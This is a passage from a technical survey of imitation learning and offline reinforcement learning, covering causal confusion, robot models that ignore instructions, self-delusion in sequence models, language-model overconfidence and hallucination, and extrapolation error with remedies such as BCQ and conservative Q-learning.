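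An earlier remedy, by Bansal and colleagues, randomly blanks out inputs during training that might reveal past actions, so that the policy cannot depend on them. This helped in the MountainCar and Hopper tests of de Haan and colleagues, though less than searching for the causes did. In the tests of Wen and colleagues, it did worse than plain cloning on five of the six robots, where the previous action was spread over all the joint positions and so could not be blanked out as a single input. The search for causes did no better on Hopper there, scoring 145, apparently because its features were not disentangled. As Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) remark in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, each form of the problem has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that one of these fixes carries over to another form.

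### Whether the problem is causal

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) attributes causal confusion to covariate shift, not confounding. The shift arises because the policy's actions feed back into its own inputs. The supposed confounder, Z, consists of the previous state and action, and the recordings in the experiments above contain both. More importantly, the expert chooses an action by looking at the present state s, so the response to s is the same whether s came about naturally or by intervention: P(a | s) = P(a | do(s)). By the usual definition, this means there is no confounding.

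On this view, the copier in the 1,000-step example is a badly fitted policy. The rule "repeat the last action" fails at the 50 switches, and a flexible enough network with enough recordings would learn what the driver was responding to. A network that can't fit everything will make some errors, and the copier makes all of its errors at the switches, where they do the most damage in use.

According to Spencer and colleagues, how severe the damage is depends on whether any policy the network can represent matches the expert, and on how much more often the clone visits a state than the expert did. They bound this ratio of visits by a number C. In the table, as before, T is the task length, ε is the error rate on the expert's states and u is the penalty for one mistake.

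| Regime | Network can match the expert | Expert visited the clone's states | Bound on cloning's extra cost | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not needed once the match is exact | Falls to zero | More recordings |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least 1/C as often | The smaller of TCuε and T²ε | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Some of them never | T²ε | Asking the expert again |

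They suspect that many real problems belong in the middle row, and for these they propose reweighting the recordings, which requires no new questions to the expert. The clone drives in a simulator to show which situations it spends its time in. Training then gives more weight to the recorded steps that resemble those situations, and the cycle repeats. The copier, for instance, would spend most of its time standing at green lights. The driver did so only for the moment before pulling away, so those few steps would come to get most of the weight in training. If the weights are off by γ on average, the extra cost is at most Tu(ε + γ).

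Their paper has no experimental support for the proposal because plain cloning, with 25 demonstrations, already came close to the expert on most of the standard simulated tasks, which left little to improve. It scored 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah against 4,487. It did less well on Ant, a four-legged robot, scoring 3,353 against 4,186. They also report reasonable results from repeating the experiments of de Haan and colleagues with stronger optimization and other kinds of network.

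They seem right about the experiments. Some of the clones that received the previous action caught up when they had many more demonstrations, as we would expect if the problem is a shortage of data. The Atari tests with human players are inconclusive because they averaged fewer than 80 minutes of play per game.

But the argument holds only if the recordings have full support, meaning that they contain every combination of features at least occasionally. Suppose the brake light always comes on in the same frame the driver brakes. Then no recorded frame separates "brake when the light is on" from "brake for pedestrians", and recording more of the same driving won't help. Someone has to cover the light or switch it on by hand. De Haan and colleagues are right about that case, and also that error on held-out recordings can't show which features a policy depends on. Spencer and colleagues accept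 the causal account when the expert responds to something unrecorded, since cloning then fails even with unlimited data.

The dispute matters in practice because it affects how to fix the problem. More recordings and a better network should work if the recordings contain enough exceptions to the false rule, but if they contain almost none, someone has to change what gets recorded.

### Robots that ignore part of the task

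A vision-language-action model is a network, pretrained on images and text, that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Robot demonstrations tend to be uniform. If every demonstration of a task shares the same background or camera angle, the model can identify the task from the image alone, without using the instruction.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several such models on two tasks, each filmed from its own angle, and then swapped the angles. With the original angles, π0 succeeded 70% of the time. After the swap, it performed the task that matched the camera angle in 99% of trials and never completed the instructed one. A smaller model, SmolVLA, never followed the angle, but it completed only 10% of the swapped trials. Replacing SmolVLA's pretrained network generally made it worse, and neither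 the network's size nor its benchmark scores predicted the outcome. All the models learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone don't determine whether a model takes the shortcut.

Their remedy, task scrubbing, resembles the one for copycats. During training, an added classifier learns to identify the task from the image features, while the features are adjusted to make it fail. With scrubbing, π0 followed the camera angle in none of the swapped trials, completed 48% of them, and did almost as well as before on the usual ones. Scrubbing worked less well on a newer model, π0.5. One of its three training runs still followed the angle about 90% of the time, and average success with the usual angles dropped from 66% to 45%. Oddly, a simple classifier trained afterward could still identify the task from the image features. Scrubbing apparently works by keeping those features unstable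 during training, which makes the instruction a more reliable clue.

Even a model that uses the instruction can use it wrongly. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the robot first closed its gripper. Five of the six models they tested went almost exclusively to where the object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. When the scene stayed the same and the instruction named a different object, three models went where the scene's original task would have taken them. π0 and two related models mostly went to where the newly named object had been during training, because they had learned to treat the name as a sign for a location.

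In π0.5, the instruction affects the movement by two routes. One goes through the image, where the object's name helps to locate it, and the other goes directly from the words to the action. By a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With every object in its familiar place, the model reached the object in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route, so an ordinary test would not have shown that the two routes conflict. Strengthening the image route and subtracting the direct route while the robot acts raised task success after such swaps from 16.6% to 40.8%, with no further training.

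### Changing what the demonstrations contain

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more demonstrations remove such shortcuts. A robot had to put a named object into a named container. After training on 500 demonstrations, π0.5, the model controlling the robot, succeeded in 42% of 50 test layouts. In separate trials, it went for a distracting object near its wrist camera 68% of the time, and when its gripper had closed on nothing, it lifted anyway 82% of the time. Doubling the demonstrations raised success to 48%, but the two failure rates barely fell, to 66% and 80%.

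They explain this with a quantity from information theory. Let d be the decision the robot has to make, s the convenient sign and e the evidence that ought to settle the decision. The conditional mutual information I(d; e | s) measures how much the evidence adds to knowledge of the decision once the sign is known. In successful demonstrations it can be close to zero for two reasons. The sign and the evidence may always agree, as when the target fills the wrist camera's view because the operator is reaching for it. The decision may also never vary, since an expert whose grasps succeed always lifts after closing the gripper. More demonstrations of the same kind do not change the quantity. In terms of the dispute above, these recordings lack full support.

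The method changes the recordings in three ways. It edits distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the path of the grasp, so that the recorded action remains correct. It replaces short instructions with detailed captions. It also adds segments of random and failed movements, relabeled with what the robot actually did. With 500 demonstrations, success rose to 84%, attraction to the distractor fell to 20%, and lifting after an empty grasp fell to 24%. With 1,000 demonstrations, success reached 96%. The 84% comes from fifty layouts, so its margin of error is about ten points, but the improvement over plain training is much larger.

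Without its wrist camera, the robot also resisted distraction, choosing the distractor in only 12% of trials, but its success rate fell to 26%. The altered training kept the useful responses. The robot still selected the instructed object 90% of the time and lifted 92% of the objects it had securely grasped. But this training can't teach a movement that nobody recorded, so relabeling a failed grasp doesn't show the robot how to try again.

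People can also indicate what matters to them while they demonstrate a task. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded where their Atari players were looking and trained the clone's image features to be most active in the same places, so no eye tracker is needed once the clone is in use. Compared with plain cloning, average scores rose by 27.1% when the previous action was shown on the screen and by 13.0% when it wasn't. In simulated driving, the gain was about 8%. In Q*bert, training with gaze recovered less than half of the score lost by showing the previous action, reaching 5,840 against 8,646 for plain cloning on the clean screen. Gaze also helps only with misleading features that have a location in the image. The method isn't designed for the copycat problem, where the misleading information comes from the past.

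Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, have the teacher tell the robot what the task depends on. If a cup always stands beside a bowl during the demonstrations, a robot may otherwise learn to reach for the spot next to the bowl. The teacher therefore attaches a marker to the cup and describes in words what matters, and the robot learns to filter its camera images accordingly. Despite this extra work, people in the user study needed less total time to train the robot.

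### A correction that copies its own input

In November 2026, Guo and colleagues proved that one form of causal confusion persists no matter how much data there is. A factory uses a large model to control a robot. The model can almost do the job, and an operator takes over when it makes a mistake. Engineers train a small network to output a correction, which the robot adds to the large model's action, instead of retraining the large model. Let a_b be the action of the large model (the base), a_h the operator's action, and x the camera images and the robot's position. The correction Δ should equal a_h − a_b.

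It seems natural to tell the small network which action it is correcting. But then its error is

Δ(a_b, x) − (a_h − a_b) = [a_b + Δ(a_b, x)] − a_h

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that imitates the operator's whole action. Every correction network of this kind corresponds to exactly one such policy, with the same error on every example, so training the correction is the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch, whatever the recordings or the measure of error. The network can cancel a_b by copying its input with the sign reversed, but it must then work out the full action from the images, in exactly the situations where the much larger model failed.

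The theorem establishes that the two problems are equivalent, but doesn't by itself show that the robot will fail. The evidence for failure comes from a simulated task in which a robot places a soft pad on a target. The large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a correction network that received the large model's action lowered success to 40.0%, often because the gripper hovered over the target until time ran out. A network that received only the size of the intended movement raised success to 95.0%. On a real robot that plugs connectors into sockets, two hours of takeovers raised success from 10.0% to 53.3% with the second design, while retraining the large model on the same data reached 20.0%. Each real-robot figure is based on 30 attempts.

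More data can't remove the equivalence, but enough data and a large enough correction network could make it harmless, because a good clone of the operator would also do the job. Spencer and colleagues would expect this. Removing the large model's action from the correction network's input doesn't completely rule out the shortcut either. The large model computes its action from the images, the robot's position and the instruction. On a single task, if the large model acts without randomness, an unlimited correction network could reconstruct that action and cancel it as before. A small network trained on a few hours of takeovers can't do that, so learning a modest correction is easier.

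## Imitating people who knew something the AI does not

Cloning can fail even with unlimited recordings if the expert acted on something that the recordings leave out, such as how ill a patient looked. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a small game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert had been told. In every recording, the opened box holds the prize.

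A model trained on these recordings predicts the expert correctly. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert chooses, and once the expert has opened one, it predicts a prize with probability 1. When the model plays in the expert's place, it picks a box at random, because it has no better prediction of what the expert would do. It then predicts a prize with probability 1 again, although the true probability is 1/2.

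Write θ for the box that holds the prize and a for the box that the player opens. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ=1 | a=1) = P(a=1 | θ=1) · P(θ=1) / P(a=1) = (1 · 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

If the model opens box 1 at random, its choice has nothing to do with θ. The chance of that choice is the same wherever the prize is, so it cancels:

P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = P(θ=1) = 1/2

The predictions about the prize follow from these:

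P(prize | a=1) = 1 · 1 + 0 · 0 = 1

P(prize | do(a=1)) = 1 · 1/2 + 0 · 1/2 = 1/2

What the player finds in the box, o, is good evidence about θ whoever opened it. The full rules for updating are therefore

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Inferring a hidden fact θ from an expert's action a requires the factor P(a | θ), the chance that the expert would take that action if θ were the truth. This factor must be left out when the model chose the action itself. Self-delusion is the error of leaving it in, which makes a sequence model (one that predicts each item in a series from the items before it) treat an action it generated as evidence about hidden facts.

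We can't tell from the recordings alone whether to drop the factor. Suppose a host hides the prize in whichever box the player has chosen. The recordings would look the same, but the model would be right to expect a prize every time, because the choice determines where the prize is. To apply the right rule, we have to know whether the prize was hidden before or after the player chose.

### A series of choices

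In a longer task, the model should learn from everything it observes and from none of its own past actions. Its next action then comes from

P(next a | do(past a), past o) = Σ_θ P(next a | θ, past) · P(θ | do(past a), past o)

A simple way to draw an action from this sum is to sample one value of θ from the current probabilities and do what the expert would do if that value were correct. This is Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options of unknown value. It explores because it sometimes acts on an unlikely θ, and the result is evidence for or against that θ. Ortega and colleagues say the resulting policy converges to the expert's under broad conditions.

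They tried both rules on a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The model played three runs of 20 rounds with each rule. When it counted its own pulls as evidence of which arm was best, it settled on the best arm in one run and on a wrong arm in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times, received five payouts and never tried the best arm. When it ignored its own pulls, it pulled the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds of every run.

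An expert pulls arm 3 with probability 0.6 if it is the best and 0.1 if it isn't, so each expert pull multiplies the odds on arm 3, against any other arm, by 6. A pull that pays nothing divides the odds by 3, because the best arm pays nothing 25% of the time and a worse one 75%. A model that applies both factors to its own pulls therefore doubles its odds on arm 3 every time arm 3 fails to pay. This reasoning would be sound if an expert were pulling, since an expert who keeps choosing an arm that doesn't pay probably knows it is the best.

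### Asking the expert during training

Engineers usually can't apply the corrected rule directly, because nobody has written down what θ is or how it influenced the expert. Ortega and colleagues propose a form of training, called counterfactual teaching, that leads a network to the same probabilities. The network acts while an expert who knows θ watches. At each step, the network gives a probability for every action and draws one. The expert then reveals which action they would have taken, and the loss is −log of the probability that the network gave to that action. But the network's own action, not the expert's, goes into the history, and the task continues from there. For observations, the loss measures how poorly the network predicted what happened. The network's draws carry no information about θ beyond what it has already observed, so it learns not to treat them as evidence about θ.

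The procedure is close to DAgger, where an expert also labels states that the learner reached. DAgger addresses the problem of unfamiliar states, which matters less as the clone gets better at predicting the expert. Self-delusion affects even a model that predicts the expert perfectly, so a larger model or more data won't remove it.

Fixed recordings can't provide this kind of teaching. If the network opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 2 that time. Even recordings of every possible sequence wouldn't be enough. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires some assumption about what the hidden facts might be.

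The problem disappears if the observations reveal the hidden fact. If the frog croaks and the recordings include sound, the croak reveals where the prize is before anyone chooses, so the model's own choice can't distort its prediction of the location. Ortega and colleagues expect the observations in many real tasks to be rich enough that self-delusion does little harm.

### When cloning can still match the expert

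Someone who can draw a causal graph of the task can check before training whether a clone is sure to do as well as the expert. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, call the expert's performance imitable if the recorded variables determine a policy π such that

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every possible world that fits the graph. Here y is how well the task went, which the recordings don't include.

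In the simplest case, the clone observes every direct cause of the expert's action (the action's parents in the causal graph), and no hidden factor links that action to anything else. The clone then matches the expert's performance if it copies the expert's probability of taking each action given those causes. This result justifies ordinary behavior cloning.

A more general test, the π-backdoor criterion, also covers clones that see less than the expert did. It uses the causal graph with every arrow out of the action deleted, so any remaining association between the action and the outcome comes from their common causes, including whatever the expert knew. If the action and the outcome are independent in this graph given some set Z of variables that the clone can see, copying P(action | Z) matches the expert. If no such set exists, no policy is guaranteed to match the expert.

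Zhang and colleagues apply the test to highway driving filmed by drones. The footage gives the speeds and positions of the driver's car and the car in front (Z), but not the tail light of the car in front (L), which the driver also watches. L affects both the driver's action X and how well things turn out:

X ← L → Y

Deleting the arrow from X to Y leaves this path open, and the clone can't see L, so the test fails. In a version of the example where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver always scores 1, but a clone that perfectly reproduces the driver's recorded behavior scores 0.5.

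If there is no arrow from L to Y, the graph passes the test. The light still influences the driver, but it affects the outcome only through what the driver does. The clone doesn't observe the light, but it brakes as often as the driver does at each value of Z, which is enough to produce the same distribution of outcomes.

A failed test means cloning falls short in at least one world that fits the graph, but not necessarily in all of them. Zhang and colleagues show that the recorded data sometimes make imitation possible when the graph alone doesn't. Whether imitation works can also depend on the situation. In *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) consider a clone that doesn't know the speed limit. It drives at the expert's average speed, which is too fast for winding roads and too slow for highways. In heavy traffic, however,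 the expert's speed doesn't depend on the limit, so the clone can match it. One quick test is enough to check an ordinary graph, but exceptions like this one make the problem NP-hard, meaning no known method settles every large case quickly.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) extends the criterion to several actions in a row, where testing each action separately isn't enough. In one of the paper's examples, the expert's first action copies a hidden coin flip. A signal then shows whether that coin and a second hidden coin landed differently, and the expert's second action copies the signal. The two actions together always give the right result. A clone can see the signal and copy the second action exactly. But that action is right only in combination with the expert's first, which the clone has to guess, so the clone succeeds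 only half the time.

The sequential test therefore works backward from the last action, replacing each of the expert's actions with the clone's before checking the preceding one. An early action can fail the check as long as later actions cut off its effect on the outcome.

### When later observations supply the missing fact

A clone may not need to match the expert from the first step. If a driver knows that the road is icy, a clone can find out from how the car slides. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study tasks in which a hidden fact is set at the start of each episode and then stays fixed. They prove that the learner's average reward per step approaches the expert's as episodes get longer if

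- the history eventually reveals what matters about the hidden fact, and some available policy can make use of it;
- the expert could recover from any early mistake at a limited cost, H;
- the learner trains on its own runs, with either an expert to query or an environment to practice in.

If the error on the learner's own runs levels off at ε instead of falling to zero, the learner loses at most εH per step. The bound for cloning from recordings adds up every error since the start of the episode, and on some tasks the loss is that large.

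They tested this on a five-armed game in which the learner sees noisy feedback on each pull. Cloning from recordings either matched the expert or failed badly, and a slight change in the amount of noise could switch it from one to the other. When it failed, the clone repeated its first pull for all 2,000 steps, so it was right in about one episode in five. The learner that trained on its own runs matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Cloning worked under a wider range of conditions when the expert made more mistakes. This follows from the odds calculation above, because an unreliable expert's pulls are weaker evidence, so a clone that wrongly treats its own pulls as evidence is misled less.

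The same thing happened with HalfCheetah. The expert knew its target speed, while the learner saw only whether it was going too fast or too slow. Giving a clone the last five steps of history should have helped it find the right speed, but it lowered the clone's average reward. DAgger had no such sharp drop and ended up predicting the expert's actions better with history than without. Swamy and colleagues connect this to the copycat problem, and they doubt that any remedy that uses only recordings can have strong guarantees.

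Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, offer a guarantee for fixed recordings under stronger assumptions. They separate what only the expert knew from noise that nobody saw. For example, an airline's pricing staff know about holidays and events that are missing from the data, while fluctuating operating costs also affect the recorded prices without the staff's knowledge. If the noise is added to the action and fades within k steps, the history from more than k steps ago is unrelated to today's noise, so the method can use that older history to filter the noise out. This gives an estimate of the expert's average action given the history. But the average is taken over histories that an expert produced, so a clone that uses its own past actions as input can still misinterpret them.

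### Text by people who knew the answer

When a language model writes, its words are its actions. The people who wrote its training text often knew things that the text doesn't show. For example, someone who writes down a stranger's date of birth has usually looked it up, but the text shows only the date.

The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues that this teaches models to guess with confidence. Let x be the next words and h what the author knew. A model that can't see h learns the average

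P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) · P(h)

Drawing words from this average gives the same result as guessing h and then writing as if the guess were known to be true. The model will also ask questions or admit ignorance as often as the authors needed to, which may be much less often than the model needs to. Where the model has more information than the authors had, it makes the opposite error and looks up facts it already has.

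Self-delusion can then make the first guess worse. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model with no information about who wrote a research paper, which happens to write "Maxwell". In human text, someone who names an author usually has a reason, so the model continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author. The corrected rule would stop the model from treating its own guess as evidence, but the model would still name someone at random, just as it would still open a random box.

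Another forum post, *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, suggests that imitating an ideal expert doesn't teach a model to notice its own confusion. The model would first have to write something confused, which the expert never does. The post doesn't consider this the only reason models report their confidence poorly, since examples of the right behavior are also hard to produce.

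The best-known explanation of why models state falsehoods doesn't require the writers they learn from to have hidden knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model fitted to entirely accurate text will still make errors about facts that follow no pattern. The error rate is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect wrong answers to at least 20% of questions about birthdays. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that claims it gives a 30% probability are true about 30% of the time.

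The 2025 paper attributes much of the remaining overconfidence to later training. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks it examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than admitting uncertainty and sometimes scores better. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument against grading by accuracy alone. The 2025 paper proposes telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so guessing improves the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 90%.

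The GPT-4 result is consistent with the argument about imitation, because a model can assign accurate probabilities and still write an answer that sounds too certain. A model that gives each possible birthday a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, but when it has to write an answer, it draws one date and states it as flatly as an author who had looked it up. Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. The differences between the answers reveal the model's uncertainty, but a user who asks only once can't see them.

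Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence that text beyond a model's knowledge can teach it to make things up. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learn new facts more slowly than facts that fit what they already know. Once a model has learned the new facts, it may make more errors about facts it already knew.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, came closest to a controlled test, because their expert and learner were the same model. The expert saw the full solution to each mathematics problem before answering. The researchers counted words that mark doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". Answers contained an average of 182.5 of these words when the model had not seen the solution and 8.8 when it had. They then trained the model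 on 800 correct answers, either all written with the solution or all written without it, and tested it on new problems without solutions.

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.79 | 92.19 |
| Written without the solution | 51.04 | 90.93 |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.21 | 65.52 |

All the training answers were correct, so wrong answers in the data can't explain the drop. But the answers written with the solution in view were also about six times shorter, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop came from the loss of doubt and how much from the loss of intermediate steps.

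Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the best a student without the solution can do is average its teacher's probabilities over all the solutions the teacher might have seen. They also prove that this average is at least as uncertain as the teacher typically is. This result and the previous one can both be true, although they look like opposites, because a student may be very unsure which line of argument to start and still write the one it picks without any sign of doubt.

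### Training on the model's own outputs

Developers train most language models further on text that the models wrote themselves. Douglas and colleagues tested how this affects self-delusion, using a game about a padlock with 15 switches. Ten settings of the code are the same in every game, and the other five change. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so their locks always opened when they finished. A small model trained on these games was far too sure that the lock would open after its own moves. The gap between its predictions and the truth, by a standard measure, was 1.39. Further training on its own games, with the failures labeled, reduced the gap to 0.18. Its rate of finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because practice can't reveal the five settings that change each game.

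A model that predicts better won't necessarily look for the information it lacks. Suppose that in the game with the boxes, a player can pay a small fee to look inside before choosing. The expert already knows where the prize is and never pays. A model that learns by counterfactual teaching will correctly put its chances at 1/2, but it will never pay either, because the expert advises opening a box at every step.

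Kim and colleagues found a similar failure when the model wrote its own answers and a copy that could see the solution graded every word. This is close to counterfactual teaching, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised accuracy from 54.7 to 56.0 and slightly increased the number of words expressing doubt. That kind of training rewards checks that catch mistakes, even if someone with the solution would never have needed them. On chemistry questions, learning from the informed copy shortened the answers and quickly improved the scores. Kim and colleagues think that doubt matters more when a model faces varied and unfamiliar problems.

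It also matters where the informed teacher intervenes. Hossain and colleagues cut off a small model's attempts partway and let it continue with or without the solution. When an attempt had been heading for a wrong answer, the model reached the right one 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without. When an attempt had been heading for the right answer, it got there 99% of the time with the solution and 95% without. The teacher's access to the solution makes little difference in these cases, so the student can do what the teacher recommends. Training only on the student's successful attempts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 3.8 points over the original models. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), describes another approach, in which a second teacher sees the answer without the problem. That teacher's recommendations can come only from the answer, and training then leaves those recommendations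 out.

None of this ensures that a model will tell users how sure it is. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes tests on questions that a web search couldn't settle, such as who would win the next Academy Awards. The chatbots were overconfident even though they had all been through later training.

The network may already contain the missing information. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a model's stated confidence averaged 67.5% on a group of questions it answered correctly 14.1% of the time. A separate classifier that read the model's internal activations gave an average estimate of 19.1%. Training the model to state the classifier's estimates lowered its average stated confidence to 29.5%. When the model was trained on its own earlier confidence statements instead, the average was 75.6%.

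Reinforcement learning can also directly reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes a method called RLCR, which trains a model to reason about its uncertainty and state a confidence along with its answer. When the model wrote several answers to a question, choosing the one with the highest stated confidence improved accuracy. The reward in such training depends on whether the model's own answer is right, so the model can't earn it just by sounding like someone who knew the answer.

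## Choosing better actions from records of human decisions

An AI that copies a doctor perfectly treats patients exactly as well as the doctor does. To do better, it must sometimes choose differently, so it has to estimate how well other choices would have turned out. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of records, with no new interaction, to learn a policy that seeks reward. Each record contains a situation s, the action a taken, a reward r that scores the result (perhaps 1 if a patient survives and −1 if not), and the next situation s′.

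Records contain plenty of evidence about what people usually do but little about the alternatives. If doctors give a certain dose to one patient in 200, then 10,000 records contain about 50 examples of it. Those 50 patients differ in age, weight and illness, so for many kinds of patient there may be no example. Doctors make any choice that improves on the usual one less often, so the AI has to judge it on little evidence.

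### How one update favors overestimates

Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for slightly less, by a factor γ per step. To learn from one record, the method moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward a target:

target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the record, but the method chooses the next action a′. It compares its estimates for every possible action in s′, including those that nobody took there, and picks the action with the highest estimate.

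Suppose there are five possible actions in s′, each truly worth 10. People always took the first one, and its estimate is correct. The network estimates the other four from similar situations, with errors of +4, +2, −1 and −5. These errors average zero, but the method takes the highest estimate, so it values s′ at 14. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the target is 14.86 instead of 10.9. The action that led to s′ is therefore overvalued by almost four points, and later updates pass the error back to earlier situations.

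An agent that can still act corrects such mistakes. It tries the action it values at 14, receives 10, and lowers the estimate. Overestimates can help it, because they lead it to try unfamiliar actions. An agent that learns only from fixed records can't make this correction, so its policy settles on whichever actions it overrates most.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named the problem extrapolation error, which is error in the estimated value of actions that the records contain rarely or never. An action may be missing from the records, or it may appear too few times to show how often it works, as when the only patient who received a drug happened to recover. Even with enough examples, training mainly reduces error on the common actions, while the new policy may mostly take the rare ones. Unlike compounding error in a cloned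 policy, which begins when the policy acts, extrapolation error is already present during training.

### Worse than the agent that collected the data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how serious this is on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose the actions with the highest estimates. In each of three tests, one DDPG agent controlled the robot and collected data, and a second learned only from that data.

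- In the first test, the collecting agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, and the second agent learned from everything it had experienced.
- In the second, both agents learned at the same time from the same growing set of records, but only one of them chose the actions.
- In the third, a fully trained agent supplied a million steps of expert behavior.

In all three tests, the agent that only watched did much worse than the agent that acted. Its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. When trained on the expert's data, it soon preferred actions the expert never took, and it failed to learn the task.

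The second test is the most informative because the two agents had the same algorithm and data, and differed only in their starting networks and in which of them acted. The acting agent took actions it had overestimated, and the results entered the records, so it learned from its mistakes. The watching agent had different overestimates, and the records contained little that could correct them. The gap between the two was large in every trial.

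### Restricting the choice to recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, the batch constraint, limits the policy to actions that resemble those in the records (the batch). In a small problem with a separate entry for every situation and action, this changes only the maximum:

target = r + γ · max over a′ recorded in s′ of Q(s′, a′)

In the example above, people only ever took the first action in s′, so the method would value s′ at 10, which is correct.

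If every action always has the same result, the constrained method provably finds the best policy that the records can support. From any recorded situation, this policy does at least as well as the people or programs that supplied the data. It can do better by combining the good parts of different histories, such as one driver's approach to a junction and another's exit. The proof requires that every situation a recorded action leads to also appears in the records, unless the task ends there. The guarantee doesn't apply when results are partly random, as in medicine, because a single record shows only one possible result.

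For continuous actions such as joint movements, no two records match exactly, so the practical version, BCQ, trains a second network to propose actions like those in the data. It adjusts these proposals slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The method is close to behavior cloning when the network proposes a single action with no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary value learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited. BCQ matched or beat the agent that collected the data in every test, although cloning did best when the data came from an expert. In another test, the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this demonstrator because the value estimates helped it pick out the good actions.

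The constraint also rules out good actions that people seldom take. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) use a version for games with a short list of actions, which allows an action only if its probability in the records, divided by that of the most common action, is above a threshold τ. If τ is 0.3 and doctors choose the usual treatment 60% of the time, the policy can't use any treatment they choose less than 18% of the time, however well it works. At τ = 0 every action is allowed, and as τ approaches 1 the policy comes closer to simply imitating the people in the records.

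"Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" compared several methods on Atari games, using 10 million steps from one partly trained agent. Most of the methods did worse than that agent. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) matched or exceeded it, but the paper describes the result as similar to robust imitation, which is modest for a method meant to find better actions. By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues reported in the same year that standard algorithms did about as well from fixed records as an agent that could play the games. Their records covered 50 million steps from every stage of an agent's training, so the behavior in them was much more varied. Extrapolation error, the misjudging of actions that are rare in the records, therefore depends heavily on how varied the recorded decisions are. Hospitals that follow the same guidelines produce data more like the records from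 the single partly trained agent.

### Pessimism about untried actions

Another approach allows every action but lowers the estimated value of the unfamiliar ones. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training error:

α · (average Q of the new policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ · (squared distance from the target)

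Training makes this sum as small as possible, so it lowers the values of actions that the new policy favors and raises those of actions people took. The weight α sets how strongly. With π for the new policy and b for the policy behind the records, as before, the minimum for a single situation is at

Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a | s) / b(a | s) − 1)

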